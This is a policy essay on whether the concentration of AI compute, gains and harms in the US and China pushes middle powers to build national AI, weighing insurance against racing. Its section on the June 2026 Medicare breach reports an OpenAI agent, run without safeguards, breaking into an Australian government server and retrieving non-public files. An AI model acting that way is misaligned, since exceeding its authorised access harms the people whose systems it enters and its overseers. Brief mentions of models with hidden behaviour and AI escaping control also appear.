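# Uneven Global Distribution of AI Harms and Benefits: Does It Drive Countries to Race?

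## Who builds frontier AI, who gains from it and who bears its harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, rather than do one job such as recognising faces. A frontier model is usually ordinary a year later. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, but people in almost every country use them, and an attack or accident involving one can cause harm anywhere.

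Some writers on AI policy predict that countries expecting the harms of AI without its benefits will build their own AI, and that having more builders will increase competition and leave less room for agreement on safety. Others think these countries will respond differently.

### Where the chips and the developers are

To build a frontier model, a company needs data, engineers and a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Compute is the easiest of these to count because customs officers record chip shipments. In its running data collection *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from these records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

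A larger figure is widely cited. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of AI computing, and credits Epoch AI. That figure seems to come from Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. The customs figure is newer and leaves the rest of the world with nearly twice as large a share.

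China's share of the world's AI compute is the least certain figure here. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts it at about 11% measured by the electrical capacity of data centres, but only about 5% measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, reached China illegally through 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in the country. *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at about 5% of the world's AI compute and about a quarter of its economic output.

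Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This share is close to the 72% above only by coincidence, since the 72% measures where chips are located, regardless of who owns them.

Few companies build frontier AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and place France's Mistral and the United Arab Emirates' G42 one tier below. In a chart that runs to August 2026, the commentator Poleg attributes nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models to the United States and China. The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports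 that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, and that the American lead in model performance was under three percentage points. Private investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but these figures exclude state funding, which counts for more in China.

Even the leaders depend on others. Almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records. (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.)

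For most of the world the dependence is more basic. IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, the clusters of large data centres from which companies rent out computing. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries have AI chips, and only 24 countries have infrastructure that can train models. Researchers call the countries that host advanced chips the "Compute North". These countries get priority access to the chips and have legal authority over them, while countries in the "Compute South" must rent. Renting is often sensible, just as most countries buy their airliners from abroad. But a government in the Compute North can tax, restrict or stop the supply, as Washington did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

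Dependence on foreign AI has led to interest in sovereign AI, a government's effort to control the AI models, computing or data its country depends on. Much of the discussion comes from middle powers, which are countries with economic or diplomatic weight that host no frontier AI developer, such as Canada, Australia and most of the larger European states. Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. The term "sovereign AI" is loosely defined, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products under this label. These products give buyers more control, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that they often rearrange a country's dependence instead of ending it.

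A country may not control the data centres on its soil, because the companies that run them may answer to a foreign government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value of the projects with a reported AI use. Investment value is a rough proxy for compute, used because few projects publish their chip counts. Projects making up 36% of the value had no identifiable operator. These operators are probably less often American than the identified ones, because American cloud companies are easy to spot. Still, the 48% share is enough to show that a government can pay for a data centre at home and have it remain subject to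 American law.

### Which gains a country can rent

Some gains from AI go to whoever uses it, and others only to whoever owns it. Productivity gains go mostly to users. *The AI Pyramid* (Khatri and Khanal, 2026) cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support workers 15% more productive on average, and novices 30%. A support worker in Kathmandu could get the same help from the same model, but Nepal's overall gain depends more on how many people there do that sort of work than on access to the model.

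The usual estimate of how exposed jobs are to AI comes from Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2024), whom Khatri and Khanal also cite. The IMF team scored occupations by how far AI can do or assist with the work, then applied the scores to each country's mix of occupations. They found that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, against 26% in low-income countries. Exposure means that AI could change the job for better or worse, so fewer people in poor countries stand to lose an office job to AI, and fewer stand to get better at one. Khatri and Khanal add that rich economies are better placed to turn exposure into gains. There are also more basic obstacles to benefiting from AI. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that 750 million people lack stable electricity and more than two billion have no internet connection.

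The IMF figures are limited because they predate the AI agents of 2026, which do a wider range of work, and because they count jobs rather than income. Income forecasts are even less reliable. Irwin and colleagues quote a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world GDP run from 1% to 45%, so nobody can say with confidence how much a poor country stands to miss. According to the same report, AI investment already added 1.3% to American GDP in the first half of 2025, a gain that goes to the country where the construction happens.

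AI companies' profits go to their owners, and the countries where their customers live collect little tax on those profits. Irwin and colleagues explain that much of what an AI company owns is intangible, such as software and trained models, so a multinational can assign those assets to an affiliate in a low-tax country and report the profits there. Even China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, Epoch AI estimates.

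Governments least like to rely on rented AI models for security. A rented model defends a network as well as an owned one, but the supplier can withdraw it. Armies and intelligence agencies use the best models for cyber defence and for drones and counter-drone systems. Nolan reports that after the June cut-off, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called these the "fundamental fault line" in warfare.

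Influence over the rules is distributed differently, and seems to follow wealth and diplomatic habit at least as much as it follows chips. Chesterman, who worked on a United Nations advisory body's report, writes that when the body examined the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, seven countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred belonged to none. The seven were the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes Italy and Canada but not China.

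### Harms that cross borders

Much of the harm from AI is a negative externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments the most responsibility for addressing the risks. The study compared roles, not nationalities, so it isn't evidence that people in some countries bear more risk than people in others. It does support the more general worry that the people who decide how much risk to take are not the ones most exposed to it.

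Would a country suffer less if it had AI of its own? That varies a lot from harm to harm.

Lacking a domestic AI developer can leave a country somewhat more exposed to cyberattacks. Attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software, and defenders can find the same weaknesses sooner if they have a capable model, whether domestic or foreign. If foreign suppliers withdraw their models, defenders can fall back on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on cyber tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it scored as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier. A country with neither its own developer nor foreign access is therefore about half a year behind in cyber defence, which is a disadvantage but leaves it far from helpless. The actual damage so far is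 hard to see. Polls of American adults in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share who had suffered a cyber incident, which is reassuring about American households but much weaker evidence about hospitals or ministries elsewhere.

Countries such as India and the Philippines, which earn foreign currency from call centres and software work, could lose some of these exports to AI. If support workers with an AI assistant handle 15% more calls, the same number of calls needs fewer workers, and a client abroad may eventually hand the whole job to software. This is an inference from how the technology works, not a measurement of trade. An AI model built in the Philippines would not bring back a contract that an American client has given to an American AI system. It might keep some of the profit at home if clients chose it, but a late starter would find it hard to win them. Cheap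 access to good models would probably help more, because local firms could then compete on price.

Catastrophic risk is the harm that domestic AI does least to reduce. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. These figures are averages of opinion, and the researchers warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Owning a model does not protect a country from an engineered pandemic, or from an AI system that escapes its developers' control on another continent, and it could make matters worse. "Competitive dynamics", the panel's label for developers and states racing to deploy AI for advantage, tied for the highest average severity of all 24 risks, at 3.49 out of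 5, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. At most, a national developer could give its government some standing when others negotiate limits.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 there was a clear example of an accident caused by an AI agent, a system that uses computer tools to carry out many-step tasks on its own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November.

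An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards on the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The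 prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same about personal information, but added "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

The delay caused more anger than the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials heard on 19 September, three months after the breach. Albanese went public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also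 raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

An Australian frontier model would not have prevented this incident. The agent belonged to OpenAI, an American company, which chose to run it without the normal safeguards. Australia's failings were a hole in a public web server and an inbox that staff checked only once a day. AI tools might have found the hole first, but Australia can rent those. A duty on OpenAI to report quickly, and a direct line to someone who would act, could have avoided the delay of about five weeks between 12 August and the day the prime minister's office heard. OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach in the nearly eight weeks before 12 August, and only closer monitoring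 of its own agents would have helped during that time. An Australian developer running its own agents could also have caused the same kind of accident. The known damage was small, so the case is poor evidence about how bad such accidents can get. It is a clear example of an externality, because Australia had to clean up after an American company's decision. The Australian government first responded with a taskforce, a rapid review and plans for an AI safety law.

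### From exclusion to a race

A country is excluded if it bears harms from AI built abroad and either expects few of the gains or lacks secure access to the technology. These two groups of countries are rather different. Malawi has little reason to expect large gains soon, while France expects large gains but worries that its access will be cut off. Of the two, only France can realistically respond by building its own frontier AI, which takes billions of dollars in compute, data and engineers, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* stresses. The countries with the strongest grievances mostly have the fewest resources to compete, so any argument that exclusion produces new competitors is in practice about middle powers.

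The argument also relies on race dynamics, meaning the pressure on each developer or state to move faster and take more risk because others may get ahead. The full argument has four steps.

1. Some countries bear harms from foreign AI and expect few of its gains, or cannot count on access to it.
2. Those countries respond by building their own AI.
3. Their programmes intensify competition at the frontier.
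4. That competition lowers safety, or blocks agreement on it.

The breach and the compute figures make the first step easy to accept. The other three steps are harder to accept, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A reader who gives each of the three a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole chain only about a one-in-three chance.

At step two, an excluded country also has several options. It can buy access and bargain for terms that make the supply harder to cut. It can regulate or tax foreign AI; Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use that governments would collect where the customer is, not where the model runs. It can join with others; Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for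 pooling on the grounds that rules alone are weak, because whoever controls the compute can ignore them when it matters most, and that a modest shared reserve would make dependence reversible. Or the country can do nothing, which costs least today and is the most likely course for a government that has no money for data centres and whose market is too small for a foreign AI company to mind losing.

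## The case that being left out pushes countries to build

Building its own AI is the most expensive option for an excluded country. Some politicians and researchers still expect or urge countries to do it, arguing that the cheaper options leave someone else in control. They share the language of sovereignty, but their positions have less in common than that suggests, and hardly any of them call for a race.

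### Carney, Macron and Bengio

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave the best-known version of the case at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, argued that great powers have turned trade, finance and supply chains into weapons, and that a middle power bargaining alone with one of them bargains from weakness. Carney's answer was to act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". AI took up one sentence of the speech. Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies, Carney said, so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft.)

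Carney described autonomy as a form of insurance and wanted countries to share its cost. In the same speech, he warned that "a world of fortresses" would be poorer and more fragile. This is much closer to a warning against a rush to build national AI programmes than a prediction of one.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, is blunter. In a May 2025 speech at the Sorbonne about Europe's failure to build its own cloud, he said there is "no such thing as happy vassalage", according to *‘There is no such thing as happy vassalage’* (Adam, 2025), whose author runs a French cloud company and so had a commercial reason to welcome the speech. *Europe refuses to be tech 'vassal' of US and China* (BSS, 2025) reports that in Berlin that November, Macron said Europe wanted to design its own technology and called this "a refusal of being a vassal". By 3 December 2026 he was speaking about AI itself, telling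 a Paris conference that Europe had to compete in AI if it did not want merely to consume American and Chinese products, according to *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术的消费者* (凤凰网, 2026). This statement comes closest to the claim that exclusion makes countries compete, though Macron also has an interest in promoting the French AI company Mistral.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, compared AI to oil at a 2026 summit in Copenhagen. Bengio said that if economies come to depend on AI and two countries control it, those two "will basically call the shots" (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI power*, 2026). Bengio also considered control by a few chief executives a bad outcome. In The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*, Bengio advised Canada to join other democracies in building AI as well as regulating it. Bengio also co-wrote *A Blueprint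 for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Bengio has warned for years about AI catastrophes and still wants democracies to build AI together, so the wish to build does not come only from national pride or commercial interest.

### Why a government might build

Fear of losing access comes up in almost every version of the argument. A supplier's government can stop the service for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. The June 2026 suspension cut off non-American users without notice. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that European states must treat their technological dependence as a priority.

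Access can also shrink without any dramatic order. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, lists several causes. AI companies limit their riskiest models to approved customers. They also vet customers more strictly because of distillation, in which rivals copy a model by training on its answers. Washington can also vary access according to a country's alliance with the United States, as it does with the F-35 fighter. The essay cites a report that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government on a trip to Japan that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos, one of the Anthropic models that Washington later withdrew. Suppliers already give some customers faster service and higher usage limits than others, so a country can lose part of its access and keep the rest.

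An excluded country could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. The essay argues that companies may stop releasing such models because they cost billions to develop and some are too dangerous to give away. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly for safety reasons. American open models trail the closed ones, and Chinese open models may contain hidden behaviour that researchers cannot yet reliably detect. The essay's argument matters because a good free model removes most of the reason to build. It seems strong for military systems but rather weak for hospital paperwork. A country can also keep using a model it has already downloaded, even if its maker stops releasing new ones.

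Defence is the field where access to the best models matters most. Unlike a translation tool, a cyber defence tool is only useful relative to what the attacker has, and a small gap can be enough for a break-in. *Against Comparative Advantage* extends the point to industries where a slight lead compounds and the winner takes most of the market. Yet the essay proposes national models that stay behind the frontier and serve as an always-on fallback. Such a fallback would be weakest in the fields where small gaps decide the outcome. It would still be better than having nothing, and it would help a country bargain over price and terms, because the supplier would know that the country could manage without the supplier's model.

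Governments' response to Mythos in the spring of 2026 suggests that countries that fear foreign AI first ask the supplier for access. Canada, the European Union and Japan asked for access to the model so that they could protect their financial systems, according to Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026), in *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI*. They could not have built their own equivalent in time. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better when they work together.

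Depending on foreign companies also exposes a country's data. The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, lets the authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds in a separate survey of national AI strategies that this worries even close American allies. But the remedy is a domestically owned data centre, which can run a foreign model, so a country doesn't need to build its own model to protect its data.

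Another motive for building is to keep the profits from AI at home. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Canadian universities did much of the research behind modern AI, and American companies then bought the start-ups and hired the researchers. In it, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, says Canada does not want to depend on hyperscalers "south of the border". But building is expensive. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, compared with C$2 billion from the Canadian government. Compute that Canada owns would be harder for foreigners to restrict, but there would be less of it than Canada can rent, and it would probably be more expensive. The money spent on it would also no longer be available to help Canadian firms use AI.

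Worry about profits can lead countries to priorities other than frontier AI. Some European analysts want to combine Europe's industrial data and know-how with American frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls this a recipe for further capture. She is just as scornful of the idea that all value depends on frontier models. In her view, Europe should hold on to its industrial data, which it can do without a frontier model.

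Another reason to build is the hope of a say in the rules. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that most of the world has little influence over how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. A country with a serious AI developer might have more influence, but the evidence for this is thin. Italy and Canada belonged to every major governance effort that Chesterman's UN body examined, though neither builds frontier AI. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private firms, not governments, write the rules of AI. If so, a seat among governments brings less influence than Carney hopes, and having a leading company at home might bring more.

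Governments copy their neighbours as well. Vietnam's strategy aims for a place among the top four countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, for AI research and applications by 2030. Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore each hope to become a leading AI hub. These targets are about rank, and a government could set them even if foreign AI had never harmed it. However, copying is hard to tell apart from reacting to the same events. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told the Berlin summit that Europe must not leave the field to two "digital superpowers", as TRT World reported. Merz and Macron were co-hosts, and they face the same suppliers, so their agreement is little evidence of who influenced whom.

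Two findings in Chatham House's survey weaken the link between exclusion and racing. First, some national models have little to do with exclusion. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI serves local languages, and Switzerland's Apertus is a public model designed for outsiders to inspect. Second, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. South Korea may come closest to being an exception. It announced $75 billion of investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants control of every layer of the technology to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the two leaders.

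### Building or depending: an illustration

A small calculation shows which of these motives can justify the cost. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose AI's benefits are worth 100 to a country (B = 100) and the harms of foreign AI cost it 40 (H = 40). Building its own AI costs 30 (C = 30), secures half the benefits and cuts the harms by a quarter, from 40 to 30. A country that relies on foreign AI gets the full benefits with probability p, the chance of keeping access, and bears all the harms. The expected results are:

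- Building: 50 − 30 − 30 = −10
- Depending: 100p − 40

Building is better than renting when −10 is greater than 100p − 40, so p must be below 0.30. A government that sees a 50% chance of keeping access should rent. If building does nothing to reduce the harms, its result falls to 50 − 30 − 40 = −20, and it is better than renting only when p is below 0.20.

More generally, let s be the share of benefits that building secures and r the fraction of harms that it removes. Building wins when

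p < s − C/B + r × H/B

The harms appear only in the last term, multiplied by r. When r is zero, they don't affect the decision, because the country suffers them whether it builds or not. A country that loses 400 to foreign AI then makes the same choice as one that loses 40. Harm gives a country a reason to build only if domestic capability would reduce the harm or give it influence over what foreign developers do. In the Medicare breach r was about zero, so the breach gave Australia no such reason.

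The threshold also depends on some assumptions that a finance ministry could reasonably dispute:

| Change to the illustration | Building wins when p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Building does not reduce the harms | 0.20 |
| Harms double to 80, and building does not reduce them | 0.20 |
| Harms double to 80, and building cuts them by a quarter | 0.40 |
| Losing access also causes disruption costing 50 | 0.53 |
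| The country builds, but also rents while it can | 0.60 |
| After a cut-off, a free open-weight model still gives 60 | never |

Only the disruption row fits Bengio's comparison with oil. Once banks and hospitals have reorganised their work around a rented model, the harm from losing it is greater than the benefits it brought. A country in that position should want its own supply even if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is slightly below 50%.

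*Against Comparative Advantage* recommends renting access while building a home model. This doubles the original threshold, because the home model then has to be worth its cost only when access fails. Building therefore looks sensible over a much wider range of beliefs about how Washington will act.

The last row reverses the result. If a free model delivers more than the country's own would, building is the worse choice at every value of p. The case for building therefore holds only if the country cannot trust open-weight models in some field or a national programme would do clearly better than they do.

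The argument so far treats the country as choosing alone, but uneven shares can also keep a country out of a joint project. Suppose, in another invented example, that several countries could develop advanced AI together, with total benefits of 100 and harms of 10 to each member. A country that builds its own instead expects benefits of 40 and harms of 30, which are higher because rushed, separate projects are riskier. The country does better by joining if its share of the joint benefits, d, satisfies 100d − 10 > 40 − 30, which means a share above one-fifth.

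A government's decision to join depends as much on its beliefs as on the share it is offered. A government that overrates its engineers and expects 60 from going alone will hold out for more than two-fifths. One that estimates the harms of separate projects at 50 will join for any share. Fear of AI accidents favours cooperation here, because the country's own project would add to the danger.

### Small and poor, large and rich

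Training a model costs about the same for any country, but the benefits grow with the size of its economy. A small poor country with a tenth of the stakes in the original illustration has B = 10 and H = 4, and still faces a cost of 30. Even if it is certain to lose access, it ends up 4 worse off by depending on others and 28 worse off by building. If harms stay at two-fifths of benefits, building is worse than depending for any country whose benefits are below 50.

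A small country's grievance may still be serious. *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, from Observatorio Global UDLAP, points out that job losses and cybercrime reach countries that share none of the gains. In Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, the consultant Guilherme Schneider gives a hypothetical example of how imported AI can add to the harm. A Latin American government buys cameras, facial recognition and policing software on credit from a foreign consortium. When citizens ask about false matches, officials learn that the code is a trade secret and that a challenge could end the financing and future updates. A government could prevent much of this for very little money and without a national model. It would need a better contract, a rule that local data stays in the country and a few engineers able to audit the system.

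A poor country might reasonably build something cheap. Suppose that adapting an open-weight model to local languages and laws costs 1 instead of 30 and secures 30% of the benefits. If B = 10 and the project doesn't affect the harms, it is worthwhile when p is below 0.20. Schneider says that Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa are investing to avoid dependence, without expecting to win. Adapting a model on this scale would not affect competition among frontier companies.

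For a large rich country with B = 1,000, H = 400 and a cost of 30, building is the better choice whenever p is below 0.57. The cost would be higher than that, because a model costs more to run the more people use it, but even at 200 the threshold is 0.40. The argument is therefore strongest for countries such as Germany, France and Japan. They also have more bargaining power, which should raise their chance of keeping access. The usual example of such power is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need. *Against Comparative Advantage* casts doubt on how much this power helps, since a country can only threaten to withhold such machines if it can endure American retaliation.

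The essay's main historical example is also a state that rejected the role others expected of it. In 1969 the World Bank judged that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that it would do better to make other things and import its steel. The Korean government backed a steel company, POSCO, anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was describing it as the most efficient steel producer in the world. The example shows that expert advice to specialise can be wrong. It is one success picked with hindsight, though, and nobody expects a frontier model to still be useful after ten years, as the best steel of 1969 was.

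Small rich countries have the money but not the scale. The United Arab Emirates has dealt with this by siding with the United States, and it will host a one-gigawatt data centre cluster for OpenAI's Stargate project. Luxembourg's prime minister, Frieden (2026), looks to the European Union instead, arguing in *An AI of Europe, by Europe, for Europe* that Europe is not destined to come third and can lead if it acts together. If ten countries with benefits of 10 each pool their efforts, their combined stakes equal those of the country in the first illustration, so the threshold returns to 0.30 and each pays 3. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that no middle power can match the leaders alone but that a group could keep some freedom of choice.

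Pooling does not remove p, however, because each member would still depend on the partner that hosts the chips to keep sharing them in a crisis. Luxembourg, for example, would rely on France or Germany instead of the United States. That would probably improve its chances of keeping access, but no European government has yet had to share a model that it urgently needed for itself.

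## The case that national AI programmes are insurance, not racing

Most governments that pay for sovereign AI aim well below the frontier, whether or not they pool their money. On one common reading, they are buying insurance, a fallback they hope not to need that would limit the damage at home if foreign suppliers raised prices or cut off access. Insurance can look like racing because both involve buying chips and training models. But a government that wants a fallback can stop spending once its hospitals and tax offices would keep running without the foreign supplier, while a government in a race has to spend more every time the leader improves.

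### What the programmes are for

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of AI projects that governments back with public money and tie to national strategy. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 184 of them up to June 2026. Infrastructure such as data centres makes up 59%, models 32% and datasets 9%. The projects come from 67 countries, 40% of which have only one, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

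*Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024), a survey by Pablo Chavez, who also co-wrote the index, found that governments building models most often said they wanted to protect a national language. An example from Taiwan shows why. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese text. When users asked for the date of National Day, the model answered 1 October, which is China's. Governments also cited culture, the economy and the fear of losing access to foreign models. Very few mentioned defence, though Chavez suspects they also had it in mind.

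Stated aims are weak evidence of real ones, but politicians have more reason to exaggerate their ambitions in AI than to hide them, so modest aims are fairly believable outside defence. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) likewise describes sovereign AI as "defensive by necessity" for most economies, with only a few that have spare capital or skills able to use it to gain influence abroad. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, also names the wish to manage dependence as the main driver of national AI programmes.

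A model can do useful work without matching the best American ones. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, the Swiss public model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model beat Meta's Llama Scout at that task.

### Importing AI, and how good the fallback must be

Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers should import frontier AI and stop trying to build it. Leicht warns them against assuming that good AI will always be on sale somewhere, which would leave them scrambling for access at the last minute. He also warns against taking frontier AI seriously but concluding that they must build it, which would waste money on a contest they will lose. The data centres behind today's American lead are much smaller than those coming online this year, so a project that promises to match last year's American capacity will be behind when it opens.

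Leicht worries most about national champions, companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere that a government promotes as its own. They would fail slowly, because a minister who has put a few hundred million into one will be tempted to wait another year, and then to force ministries and firms to use its products. Leicht gives the example of French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of a meeting failing to log into the state-approved video service, then switch to a phone call.

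Leicht ranks the risks of importing AI by severity and gives a remedy for each. A supplier may raise prices or withhold its best model, but a customer who can switch suppliers is fairly safe from that. A supplier may also ration its service when computing power is scarce. A country can't stockpile AI as it does oil, so it needs contracts with several providers in several places and some data centres of its own. The most serious risk is a complete cut-off, for which Leicht recommends secure domestic computing for national security work and a slightly inferior model from a friendly supplier, with Mistral as a joint European fallback.

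Leicht calls a cut-off a nuclear option that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. But Washington's order in June 2026 was a brief version of one, so a cut-off is more plausible than that phrase suggests. Leicht also has a stake in exports, since he co-wrote a report urging the United States to sell more AI to its allies. The cost argument, however, doesn't depend on trusting Washington.

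In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, Späth (2026) also sees no point in most countries building frontier models. Späth describes two separate contests. The United States and China compete for a lead that may be decisive, while other countries need only AI that is good enough, which they can get because open-weight models catch up with the frontier within months.

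Leicht and Späth therefore disagree about how good the fallback has to be, and the insurance argument depends on the answer. Leicht thinks small gaps matter in business and cyber defence, and *Against Comparative Advantage* makes the same claim. If that is right, the required standard rises with the frontier, and a government that cannot trust its supplier has to keep chasing the frontier, even if it calls the programme insurance. If Späth is right, the standard rises much more slowly. Späth is probably right about most public services and Leicht about cyber defence. An insurance programme is therefore most likely to turn into a race in cyber defence, the field governments say least about.

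Späth also claims that most states misunderstand their position and chase a frontier they can't reach. The CNAS index gives little support for this, since most of the projects it lists are data centres and most of the models with a disclosed origin are adapted from someone else's.

### Chatham House's four approaches

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four ways for a country to gain some control over AI.

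- **Specialise.** A country makes itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's chipmaking machines and Taiwan with the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nobody knows which parts will matter in the 2030s, and a country can lose what it has. Britain did so in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million.
- **Align.** A country commits to one superpower in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has used its money and cheap energy to get good terms from the United States. It is exposed if American priorities change.
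- **Share.** Several countries pool money, rules and bargaining power, as the European Union does. This needs trust and discipline, which small groups may manage better than large ones.
- **Hedge.** A country combines several foreign suppliers with a few strengths of its own, as Japan and Singapore do. It needs skilled staff to make the parts work together, and may attract suspicion from every supplier.

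None of these approaches requires a frontier model. Chatham House says the EU will not become a frontier leader. It recommends sharing because that makes any single member harder to isolate or coerce.

Governments mix these approaches, so the list describes policies better than it describes countries. The UAE, the standard example of alignment with Washington, released a reasoning model called K2-Think in September 2025, a few months after announcing its American-backed Stargate project. Its developers built K2-Think on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

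The Tony Blair Institute argues that no state can maximise control over AI at home, access to the best systems and coherence across its policies all at once. The institute accepts that health care and national security need some domestic computing, but thinks advocates of sovereignty often overstate how much. It also considers failing to use the best AI a threat to sovereignty. Leicht takes the same position, and it has the same weakness in both cases, because it asks countries to rely most on access to the best systems, which is what they are least able to guarantee.

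### What the American vendors sell

Many governments buy this insurance from the companies they want protection against. The July 2026 Stanford HAI survey concluded that American vendors' sovereignty products often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. Where the dependence ends up varies by vendor. The survey also found real benefits, including data that stays in the country and chips for local developers who had been last in line to get them.

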